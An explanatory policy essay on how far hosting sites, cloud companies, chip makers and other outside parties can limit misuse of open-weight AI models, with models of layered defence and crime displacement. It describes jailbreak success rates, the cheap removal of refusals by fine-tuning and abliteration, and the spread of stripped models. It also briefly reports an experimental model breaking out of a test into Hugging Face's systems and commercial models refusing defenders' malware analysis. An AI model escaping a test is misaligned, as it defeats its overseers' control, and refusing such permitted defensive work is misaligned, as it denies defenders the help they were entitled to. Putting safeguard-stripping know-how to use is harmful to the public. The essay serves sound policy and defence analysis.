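# Enforcing safety on open-weight AI models from outside the developer: how far it works as a hedge, and against which threats

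## Open-weight models and the protections that release removes

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights (its numerical parameters) anyone can download, run and modify. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed: the companies that built them keep the weights on their own computers and give customers access through a website, an app or a programming interface. This lets the company refuse a request, monitor an account or switch the model off. Once a company publishes the weights, it can do none of this to the copies that other people hold. Websites that distribute models, companies that rent out computers, chip makers and suppliers of materials an attacker would need can still act. The question of how much risk these outsiders can remove became more pressing during 2026, as open models with serious hacking ability came within months of the best closed ones.

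### Weights, tokens and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with the user's text. The program handles text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. During training, the developer feeds in an enormous quantity of text, measures how badly the model predicts each next token, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats. Running the finished model is called inference. The program computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats.

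Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu AI), has 744 billion weights and uses about 40 billion of them to compute each token. In the firm's test suite, the model writes about 43,000 tokens per task, at a cost of roughly 46 cents. At one byte per weight, the file is about 744 gigabytes. It fits on an ordinary hard disk, but running the model at a useful speed takes a server with several data-centre chips, which most people would have to rent. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) points out that smaller open models run on a personal device, so their users don't need to rent hardware.

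Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small, chosen set of examples. A law firm might use it to get better drafts, and a hospital might use it to get notes in its own format. Developers also use it to train models to decline harmful requests, and anyone who has the weights can use it to train the model to comply with them.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways of sharing a model into seven levels. They range from models that no outsider can use, through apps and programming interfaces, to models released with their training data and code and no restrictions on use. People often call any downloadable model "open source", but most developers publish only the weights, not the training code or data, and some attach licence conditions. The most important change for enforcement comes between the fourth level, where customers can fine-tune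 a model that stays on the developer's computers, and the fifth, where they can download it.

### The layers around a closed service

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm, and a closed service has several. One is refusal training, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests and suitable refusals until it turns such requests down on its own. The result is stored in the model's weights. Every other safeguard is a separate program, or a team of people, that the developer runs outside the model.

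The next layer out is a filter, usually a second, smaller model that reads what the user types, or what the main model is about to answer, and stops the exchange when the subject is off limits. Bansal, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, describes a gentler variant in which flagged requests about hacking, biology or copying the model's abilities go to a weaker model instead. Vetted defenders can use a twin called Mythos 5, which keeps its full abilities. The fallback rate was under 5 per cent. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats all the safeguards, and found none. Filters also get in the way of honest users, a difficulty Anthropic attributes to dual use. It wants defenders to scan their own code for security holes, but an intruder's request for such a scan looks much like theirs.

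A filter that judges one exchange at a time will miss an attacker who splits a job into harmless-looking pieces, so providers can also monitor accounts over many conversations. This monitoring may matter as much for deterring attackers as for catching them. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that hackers who used the best closed models never knew when they were being watched, and that their techniques and targets could be discovered afterwards. Saxe thinks this helped to limit criminal use of AI agents for about nine months. The mechanism seems plausible, but Saxe is inferring it from an absence of attacks that could have other causes, such as criminals often being slow to change tools that work.

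A provider that hosts its model can also ban accounts, and it can repair or withdraw the model. A banned user can open another account, so a ban mostly slows the attacker and removes some anonymity. Changing the model is more thorough because the provider can retrain, restrict or retire it for every customer at once, and a government can press the provider to do so. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* mentions that US officials allowed a limited return of Anthropic's Mythos models after earlier restrictions. In the same weeks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while anyone could freely download GLM-5.2, which had some abilities comparable to those of the Anthropic model that preceded them.

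### What a download leaves behind

| Layer | Where it operates | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Travels with the copy, but a skilled user can remove it |
| Filters on requests and answers | Developer's servers | Gone, unless the new operator installs some |
| Monitoring across conversations | Developer's logs | Gone; only the new operator has logs |
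| Account bans | Developer's customer records | Gone; the user needs no account |
| Repair and withdrawal | Developer's servers | No effect on existing copies |

Some developers publish a content filter alongside their weights. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), classes such add-ons as trivial to disable but still useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and for honest companies that want to build a product. Whoever runs the model takes over access control, logging, monitoring and rule enforcement from the developer, as eWeek notes, but an attacker has no reason to perform these duties.

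In August 2026, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai said it had added three safeguards to its next model, GLM-5.3: systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The company also held back the weights while a select group of partners got access first. Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay. But screening and monitoring protect a service, and only the training is part of the weights.

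Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, but never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so their results should be read with some caution. Still, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had already rated the safeguards of the earlier GLM-5.2 as mixed and found that they allowed help with developing software exploits.

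Those tests used prompts to get past a model's refusals. An attacker who has the weights can also train the refusals out, producing what is often called a stripped model. This is cheap largely regardless of how diligent the developer was, because most of a model's abilities come from the long and expensive part of its training, while refusal is added near the end and leaves those abilities in place. Removing the refusals takes far less work than building the abilities did. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the cost for GLM-5.3 as about $1,200, citing Anthropic's study. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Researchers are working on training methods that survive tampering, with partial success so far.

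### Why one stripped copy is enough

Bengio and colleagues point out that most people could not strip a model of its protections and would not want to, though highly motivated attackers remain a concern. This is less reassuring than it looks, because a model needs to be stripped only once. Whoever does it can upload the result, and public hosting sites already carry stripped models that people can use without any machine learning skill. The $1,200 is the cost per model, so spread over a thousand users it comes to $1.20 each.

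Jailbreaks for closed services spread similarly, as text that people share with one another, but the provider can notice a popular jailbreak and block it for every customer. An open-weight model stripped of its safeguards keeps working as long as somebody has the file.

Unskilled users still face limits that matter for enforcement. Removing a model's refusals adds no knowledge, so a user gets only what the model could already do. A very large model also needs hardware that most people would have to rent. And a model that only answers questions is less dangerous than one that acts. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall interviews Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, who places much of the danger in the "harness", the software that lets a model run code, open files and work on its own. Somebody has to set up the harness too, although people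 share harnesses as freely as they share models.

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are released. GitHub and Hugging Face, the best-known sites for sharing code and models, can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. But anyone who saved a copy can upload it elsewhere. AISI similarly holds that halting downloads slows a model's spread, and that a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. A company that has built a product on a downloaded model also inherits its ordinary defects, and the developer cannot make the company install a corrected version.

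The developer has to decide whether to release the weights based on a forecast of what other people may later get out of the model with fine-tuning and better harnesses. One common measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. If a model of equal ability is already on the internet, publishing another adds little risk. Bengio and colleagues argue that marginal risk is hard to estimate and that small increments accumulate. If each of ten successive releases raises the existing risk by 5 per cent, each passes a test that allows a 5 per cent increase, but together they raise the risk by 63 per cent.

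### What open weights are good for, and who makes them

The case for publishing weights anyway is strong. Universities and small companies that could never pay to train a leading model can study one, build on it, and adapt it to minority languages that no large firm serves. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and more people can look for flaws. In an MIT Technology Review article cited by *Media Monitor* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument is that open models prevent a mass concentration of power. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a December 2026 essay in the Journal of Democracy, calls them the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism. In July 2026, nearly 200 start-ups asked President Trump not to cut off the open models they build on, as Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reported.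 Anthropic, under attack from advocates of openness, replied that it had never wanted a ban. Open models can also help with security. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's investigators first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code. According to Hall, they then used a Chinese open-weight model.

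Most of the leading open models in late 2026 come from China, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Alibaba's Qwen series and DeepSeek's V4.1 models. Amazon's Ergo is a recent American entry. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) puts it 177 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Arena, a site where users vote blind between two models' answers, Kimi K3 ranked 22nd in the third week of November, K3.1 Pro 29th and GLM-5.3 30th, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The gap is smaller than these ranks suggest. Kimi K3 had 1,488 points and the leader, a version of Google's Gemini 4, had 1,527, which under the usual Elo formula means that voters would prefer Google's answer about 56 times in 100. However, Arena measures preference more than ability, and a difference that voters hardly notice in a chat may be large in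 a long hacking task. Open models are also widely used. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight.

### Who still stands between a download and harm

Before release, developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, give auditors full access, plan a staged release, or decide to keep the weights private. These safeguards all depend on the developers' willingness, and after release they cannot control existing copies. The remaining protections are enforcement points, places outside the developer's control where a third party can refuse, limit or monitor the use of a model. These third parties differ a good deal in what they can observe.

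- Hosting sites, such as Hugging Face and the Chinese ModelScope, know which files they carry and can remove one. They learn nothing about what a user does after the download.
- Inference providers run open models on their own computers and sell access. They handle the actual requests, so they can rebuild nearly every layer of a closed service if they choose to. Cloud companies that rent out bare machines know the customer and the amount of computing, but not ordinarily the conversation.
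- Chip makers have no view of either in normal operation. They could build checks into the hardware, for instance remote attestation, a signed report by which a chip proves to a distant party what software it is running.
- Suppliers of physical inputs, above all the companies that make DNA to order, can screen the order and the customer. It makes no difference to them which model the customer consulted, or whether there was one.
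- Defenders patch software, keep backups and watch for outbreaks. Their work also applies whatever tool the attacker used. In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, selected defenders with early access to a closed model found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, Fasano and colleagues write.

One company can be both a developer and an outside party. Amazon acts as a developer when it decides how to train Ergo. It also runs one of the largest clouds, and it acts as an outside party when it refuses to let a customer run another developer's stripped model there. Outside measures include those that society can take around AI, such as DNA screening. Bengio and colleagues say there is little concrete evidence of how well most of these work in an AI context.

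Whether a given party can help depends on the threat model, a description of who might cause harm, by what route, with what skill and resources, and how badly. Suppose a criminal gang wants to extort money from hospitals by using a model stripped of its safeguards, run on rented servers, to find holes in their software. Its members know some programming but could not find such holes unaided, and they have perhaps $50,000 to spend. The harm is a ransom and some days of cancelled operations. The cloud company and the hospitals' own technicians might be able to stop this, but a DNA supplier could not. If the gang buys its own chips, the cloud company can no longer help. If it settles for a model small enough to run on a laptop, it doesn't need special chips either, and only the technicians' patches protect the hospitals.

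## When a partial protection reduces risk

A cloud company that turns away criminals cannot stop a gang that has its own chips. The company's checks may still be worth having, because many gangs would rather rent. Since the checks cannot keep open models out of criminal hands, they are justified only if they reduce the number of successful attacks by enough to be worth the trouble. That depends mostly on which attackers the checks stop and what those attackers do next.

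### Hedges, catch-alls, deterrents and delays

A hedge is a measure that people adopt because it lowers expected harm in some cases, without claiming that it covers all of them. Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's damage multiplied by its probability. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, distinguishes hedging from shaping. A shaping action makes an assumption in a plan more likely to hold, and a hedging action prepares for the assumption to fail. For example, someone who hopes to eat on a restaurant's patio can shape the outcome by phoning ahead for a table. They can't control the weather, so they might hedge by bringing a coat.

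Safety in open-weight models assumes that the refusals trained into the model will hold. Researchers working on tamper-resistant training are trying to make that more likely, while a cloud company that checks its customers is hedging against the refusals failing. A hedge therefore has to work when the refusals have already failed. A filter that catches only requests the model would have refused anyway adds almost nothing, however many it catches.

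A catch-all, such as keeping the weights private, is meant to cover every dangerous use, so one clear exception shows that it has failed. A hedge is meant only to reduce risk, and it can do so despite exceptions. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a 2026 proposal to have AI chips load only certified models, describes its scheme as a hedge. Such proposals are hard to refute, because a critic who finds a way around one has only found a case that the author already conceded. Their supporters should therefore estimate how much harm they would prevent.

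A deterrent reduces the number of people who try, usually by making them afraid of the consequences, and it need not block anyone. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) describe an example in *Assessing the Aftermath*. For a few dollars a month, sites known as booters sell DDoS attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with junk traffic. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning people who searched for these services that the attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds and seems to have halted the growth of attacks on British targets for six months, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect vanished shortly after the advertisements stopped.

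A delay postpones people's success without preventing it. If a hosting site removes a model stripped of its safeguards and another copy appears a month later, everyone who wanted it gets it a month late. A single measure can block, deter and delay at once. An identity check at a cloud company blocks some customers, deters others from trying, and delays the rest by a week while they look for a false identity.

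### Five premises

The argument for a hedge needs five things to be true.

For a partial protection to reduce risk, the dangerous use must pass through the enforcement point. A state intelligence service with its own data centre never deals with a cloud company, and the people best able to avoid an enforcement point tend to be the ones who could do most harm. The argument for partial protection therefore still holds, but only for some attackers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from Concordia AI and Z.ai, note that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes expertise and substantial computing power, which many attackers will have to rent. Fewer will need to as small models improve, so any claim about how much use an enforcement point covers should be dated.

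The enforcer must be able to tell dangerous use from permitted use, which is harder than a detector's accuracy suggests because dangerous users are rare. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, 100 of them dangerous, and a detector that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 90 dangerous customers and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A company that banned everyone it flagged would soon abandon the detector, but it could instead use the flags to decide whom to check more closely. A second check with the same error rates would leave 81 dangerous customers and about 100 innocent ones, if its errors were independent of the first's. Some enforcers have an easier task because they can judge the item itself, such as a model advertised as uncensored or an order for the DNA of a dangerous virus,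 without guessing at anyone's intentions.

Protections deter an attacker when evading them costs more than the attacker will pay. Suppose a gang has one chance in ten of collecting a $200,000 ransom, so an attempt is worth up to $20,000 to it. If an attempt costs $5,000 and a new check adds $10,000, the gang carries on. If a second check adds another $10,000, the total reaches $25,000 and the gang stops. Either check would look useless if tested alone, even though the two together deter the gang. Attackers can weaken this deterrent by sharing the cost of evasion, as they do when one of them uploads a model with its safeguards removed. Sharing helps them less with costs that each attacker has to pay again for every campaign, such as renting servers under a new false name.

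A partial protection is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents exceeds the loss to legitimate users. Those users greatly outnumber attackers, and some of them are defenders, like the Hugging Face investigators whose requests commercial models refused. One option is to apply a measure only to the most capable models, where the harm at stake is greatest, but someone still has to compare the harm prevented with the loss. If a check costs two million customers $5 worth of time each per year and prevents three successful attacks, it pays for itself when the average attack does more than about $3.3 million of damage. A long shutdown at a large hospital might well cost that much, but a hijacked social media account would not.

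Outside enforcement must not encourage riskier releases. A developer who is eager to publish can claim that hosting sites and cloud companies will handle misuse. Tse and colleagues already make some releases conditional on measures by hosting platforms, which is reasonable as long as the platforms really take them. A good rule might be to give enforcement credit only for measured reductions in successful attacks, which at present would mean very little credit. Deciding on each release as though enforcement did not exist would be simpler, but it seems too strict, since a measure that halves the harm from a model does make its release safer.

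### Counting successes instead of attempts

The effect of several layers on several kinds of attacker fits into one formula:

H = Σᵢ Nᵢ × sᵢ × hᵢ × (pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × … × pᵢₖ)

H is the expected harm. For each type of attacker i, N is the number of attackers, s is the chance that an attacker succeeds with no protections in place, h is the harm from a success, and each p is the share of those attackers who get past one of the k layers of protection. A deterrent lowers N. A hedge lowers some of the p's for some types of attacker. A catch-all would lower a p to zero for every type.

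The share of attackers who get past a protection has to include those who succeed only after repeated attempts. If a filter stops half of all attempts and an attacker makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97 per cent.

The formula adds up separate types because averaging across them can mislead. If half the members of a group get past any given layer 90 per cent of the time and the other half only 10 per cent, the average for each layer alone is 50 per cent. Multiplying the averages for two layers gives 25 per cent, but 41 per cent of the group would actually get past both, because most of the people who reach the second layer are from the more able half.

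In an invented example, 900 novices and 100 skilled attackers each make one attempt. Three layers of protection let through 70, 50 and 40 per cent of the novices, and 98, 90 and 70 per cent of the skilled attackers. Every successful attempt does the same harm.

| | Novices | Skilled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance of success if nothing stops them | 0.1% | 5% | |
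| Expected successes without layers | 0.9 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Share who pass all three layers | 14% | 62% | 19% |
| Expected successes with layers | 0.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The layers stop about 81 per cent of attempts but reduce expected successes by only 46 per cent, from 5.9 to 3.2. A company that reported how many attempts it had blocked would be accurate but would make the layers look much more effective than they are, since most of those attempts would have failed anyway.

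On the same numbers, a release policy can easily cancel the gain. If the developer uses the layers to justify releasing a model with 84 per cent more risk, expected successes return to 5.9. A developer who took the 81 per cent figure at face value would conclude that only a fifth of the danger remained and accept a model with 5.3 times the risk. Expected successes would then be about 17, nearly three times as many as with the original model and no layers.

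Most of the remaining risk comes from skilled attackers, so further effort reduces risk more when it targets them. Improving the first layer until it stopped every novice would reduce expected successes by only 4 per cent. Lowering the share of skilled attackers who pass the third layer from 70 to 60 per cent would prevent more than three times as many successes.

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) gives a general rule for choosing between layers. It writes the probability of extinction as p = c × g × e, where c is the probability that a hazard causes a catastrophe, g the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and e the probability that the global catastrophe kills everyone. Halving any factor halves p, whatever that factor's starting value, so the paper advises comparing relative changes and looking for the factor that can be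 halved the most times. A factor close to 100 per cent is often the wrong choice. Once a large asteroid has struck, hardly anyone could stop the damage from becoming global, so the paper favours spending on deflecting asteroids and securing food. In the invented example, the layer that lets through 98 per cent of skilled attackers may be just as poor an investment. Returns also diminish as a layer improves, so a large budget usually ends up spread over all the layers, while a small one might do best spent on a single layer.

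### Four tiers of attacker

Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of actor. Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers have a single machine and use public software to fine-tune and edit models. Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to a model developer's.

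Tse and colleagues put more weight on how the tiers interact than on any one of them, because a professional team can strip a model and republish it for ordinary users. In the formula, one type's work then changes the numbers for another. Suppose a skilled team in the invented example packages a stripped model with a good harness. Novices who use the package pass the layers as often as the skilled do, and their chance of success rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. With all three layers in place, expected successes are now 8.6, most of them by novices. The layers still help, since there would be 14 without them, but 8.6 is more than would be expected with neither the package nor the layers. A measure that kept the package from spreading could therefore reduce risk more than one that stopped novices one at a time.

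### Where blocked attackers go

The example also assumes that attackers give up when a layer stops them. Some will try another route, which criminologists call displacement. If every burglar stopped by a new lock breaks into the house next door, the lock protects its owner but doesn't reduce the number of burglaries on the street.

The closest parallel to outside enforcement is situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding without trying to reform the criminal. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of such projects and found that displacement was the exception. When it did occur, it was on average smaller than the gains. Sometimes crime also fell among places or targets that the project had not covered, an effect known as diffusion of benefits. *The Evidence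 on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, breaks the results down by what the offenders might have changed:

| What might change | Tests | Signs of displacement | Signs of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
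| Total | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

The even balance in the bottom row comes from the tests about place. In the other 300 tests, displacement outnumbers diffusion by 84 to 52. An attacker who swaps one model for another, or an inference provider for rented chips, is changing method, and evaluators tested for a change of method only 49 times. The figures are also rough. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that the reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and that many of the studies had designs too weak to establish whether either had occurred. The figures may also miss offenders who switch to something harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

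Later work on policing mostly agrees that crime does not simply move. The College of Policing summarises a review of hot-spots policing, in which officers concentrate on the few places with the most crime. Overall, the review found a small but statistically significant benefit to nearby areas, and only one study in it reported significant displacement. Carvalho and Guerra (2025), in *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?*, studied 3,423 surprise roadblocks in the Brazilian city of Fortaleza in 2012 and 2013. An average roadblock cut violent crime in its area by 35 per cent. Crime rose by 6 per cent just after the police left, but lower crime over the next two or three days cancelled this out, and they found no sign of crime moving to blocks within 1.5 kilometres. However, they also describe a large experiment in Bogotá in which extra patrols had negligible direct effects and an estimated 872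 crimes moved to nearby streets.

Carvalho and Guerra think unpredictability may explain the good result in Fortaleza, since drivers could not tell where the next roadblock would be. Saxe's argument about monitoring closed models relies on the same mechanism. An enforcement point with fixed, published rules would lose this advantage.

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, displacement is more likely when offenders are strongly motivated, know the alternatives and have other opportunities close by. New identity checks greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, with no evidence of a move to other crimes, but career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely than opportunists to look for another way. This is a problem for AI enforcement because the motivated attackers also have the best chance of success. They also have alternatives close by. A burglar has to learn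 a new neighbourhood, while someone who loses access to one open model can download another the same afternoon. The displacement figure for AI misuse is therefore probably higher than 26 per cent.

The booter market offers a test closer to software. In December 2022, police in several countries seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters, taking about half of the working services offline. They seized 13 more the following May. Vu and colleagues found that over half of the sites from the first wave came back under new addresses, typically within a day, and every site from the second wave came back. Some operators left the business for good. The revived sites lost 80 to 90 per cent of their visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent after the first wave and hardly at all after the second, and the overall effect lasted about six weeks at most. Customers evidently did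 not follow their old suppliers, but half the market was still open to them, which may be why the attacks recovered.

In the invented example, displacement could mean that half of the successes the layers prevent among skilled attackers happen anyway by another route. Total expected successes would then be 4.2 instead of 3.2, and the reduction would shrink from 46 to 29 per cent.

### Layers that fail together

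Multiplying the shares is correct only if each share is measured on the attackers who reach that layer of protection. People often multiply figures from separate tests, which assumes that the layers fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the result depends on this assumption. Ten independent protections that each fail 10 per cent of the time all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, they fail together 10 per cent of the time, and a single protection that fails 1 per cent of the time would be ten times safer than all ten combined.

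Real layers fall somewhere in between. Suppose two layers each fail 20 per cent of the time. If they are independent, both fail in 4 per cent of cases (0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose a shared cause defeats both in 10 per cent of cases, and they fail independently in the rest. For its overall failure rate to stay at 20 per cent, each layer must fail in about 11 per cent of the remaining cases. Both then fail in about 11 per cent of all cases (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11 × 0.11), nearly three times the rate for independent layers. Adding more layers with the same weakness hardly helps, because the joint failure rate cannot drop below 10 per cent.

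Some outside protections could fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. An attacker who buys chips bypasses the controls of both inference providers and cloud companies. If several providers use the same filter, a jailbreak that works on one will probably work on all of them. Neither buying chips nor jailbreaking a filter gets an attacker past a DNA supplier's screening.

Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI systems behave as intended with seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in ability, to find weaknesses the methods share. They judged that five of the seven conditions would defeat all three of the methods that are cheapest and easiest to combine with current training. They based this on argument, not experiments, and call it exploratory. They advise that a weaker protection that fails in different cases from the existing ones can be worth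 more than a stronger one that fails in the same cases, and this applies to enforcement too. If an existing layer fails 20 per cent of the time, adding one that fails 40 per cent of the time independently reduces joint failure to 8 per cent. Adding one that fails 10 per cent of the time, but only in cases where the first also fails, reduces it to 10 per cent.

Extra layers can also change how people behave. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American nuclear facilities rushed to add guards. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards might produce less security, for three reasons. One fault might defeat all the guards together, each guard might shirk because others were on duty, and managers who felt safer might take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing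 number of guards and found support for two of the three. Similar problems could arise with open-weight models. A hosting site may skip a check because it expects the cloud company to make one, and the developer may relax because it counts on both.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out such interactions, which can help or hurt. They note that travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment. Similarly, a filter that keeps attackers from finding software vulnerabilities may also keep defenders from finding them first, which would weaken another layer of protection.

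### What a delay is worth

A delay can reduce total harm even if every attacker eventually gets through, as long as the world becomes safer in the meantime. Suppose a new model would start by causing ten incidents a month, and that this rate halves every six months as defenders patch their systems. If the model were available immediately, it would cause about 87 incidents in total. A six-month delay would cut the starting rate to five a month and the total to about 43, provided defenders kept working during the delay. A six-week delay, about as long as the effect of the booter seizures lasted, would cut the total by 15 per cent on the same assumptions.

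If nobody uses the time to prepare, the hazard stays at ten incidents a month, and a six-month delay prevents 60. Over five years that is 60 out of 600, or 10 per cent, and the share keeps shrinking for as long as people use the model. The delay helps even less if defenders start work only when the attacks begin. The hazard then follows the same falling curve six months later, and all 87 incidents eventually happen.

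So the value of a delay depends heavily on whether defenders know the model is coming and can act on it. Project Glasswing tried to use such a period by giving defenders early access. Steady halving is also a more natural assumption for software than for an epidemic, because a patch permanently closes a hole on every machine that installs it, while new vaccine factories can take years to build.

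## Model-sharing sites, inference providers and cloud companies

An attacker who wants to use an open-weight model needs a copy of it and a machine to run it on. Most people download the copy from a hosting site. They can then run it on their own machine, rent one from a cloud company, or pay an inference provider that already has both the model and the machine. Any of these companies could refuse to serve attackers, but this would stop them only if the company can identify them and they can't easily get what they need elsewhere.

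### Hosting sites

Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models, according to Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. It holds the model files, their descriptions and tags, the uploaders' accounts and download counts. It can delete a model, close an account or set conditions on a download. Once someone has downloaded a model, Hugging Face learns nothing more about its use unless that person also runs it on the site. Some people do, and Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (developed from a 2024 workshop with GitHub) points out that the host may then be able to monitor use much as an application developer can.

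Gating is the mildest condition on a download, and Hugging Face leaves it to each model's author. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that users often gain access by agreeing to share a username and an email address, though some models require more information or acceptance of specific terms. Anyone can open an email account in a few minutes, so a gate that asks only for these leaves a record but stops almost nobody. Someone who uploads a stripped copy of a gated model also has no reason to gate the copy.

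Removal is a stronger measure. Hugging Face may remove content that breaks its content policy and restrict the user's account, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) records that the company took down models relating to Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023.

Even so, stripped models have multiplied on the site. Many come from abliteration, a recent method that edits the weights so that the model can no longer refuse. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. The security company ThreatDown found that more than 6,000 models with tags such as "abliterated" and "uncensored" drew 22 million downloads in 30 days, or about 3,600 per model. The number of people downloading them is probably much smaller, because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly.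 Many of those people may only want a model that will write violent fiction.

The publishers chose these tags themselves, so a site that wanted to remove the models could find thousands with a simple search. This would work only once, because publishers would then drop the tags and the site would have to test models to find those that no longer refuse. Testing all 3 million would be expensive, but the site could test only descendants of the few dozen most capable models. Checking uploads against a list of known files would be cheaper, but it catches only exact copies, because any change to the weights gives the file a different digital fingerprint, as does the compression that publishers routinely apply.

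Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, so the model takes up less memory but loses some accuracy. It also helps stripped models spread. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original stripped models that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed versions. Some people who make compressed versions take requests. Copies end up in other accounts and file formats and on other sites, and they remain there after the original is gone.

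Three publishers made 52 per cent of the compressed versions, so Hugging Face could remove about 4,200 of them by acting against those three. The effect might not last, because compressing a model takes less skill than stripping one and other people could take over. In the meantime, users could still choose from the remaining 3,900. The police seizures of booters had the same weakness, since they left half the market open.

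Removal would still inconvenience novices. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes how Hugging Face combines hosting with file conversion and with loading features built into the programs people use to run models at home. This makes it nearly an "obligatory passage point", even for people who never use a cloud. If a file disappears from the default source, a novice has to find another copy and decide whether it is safe to open. Some won't bother, but a professional team will have kept its own copy.

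Some legitimate users would also lose out. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use stripped models and classified 25 per cent of them as explicitly malicious. The remaining 1,200 or more presumably include security tools and research projects that an ordinary model would refuse to help with.

Hosting sites also have to be willing to act. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Hugging Face removed only some of the sexual-image tools that journalists reported to it and did not ban the prolific uploaders they had named. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises that the site will remain open to every model builder, and co-wrote an open letter in favour of open weights. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, so it has little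 commercial reason to police the models on the site, but it needs export licences from Washington and could hardly ignore a government request for removals. The deal would also put the main hosting site and the leading designer of AI chips under one management, so a single decision could weaken enforcement at both.

### Licences that disappear along the way

A developer can publish a model under a licence that sets conditions on its use. Attackers will ignore the conditions, but the licence can give a hosting site grounds to remove a derivative (a model made from another model). Hugging Face staff cited the underlying project's licence in at least one early public takedown decision.

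Most popular models don't offer such grounds. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4 per cent of 500 top models carry permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which place few or no limits on use. Another 17.8 per cent have customised licences that include an acceptable-use policy, and Google's Gemma models, which make up 3.4 per cent, have a separate one.

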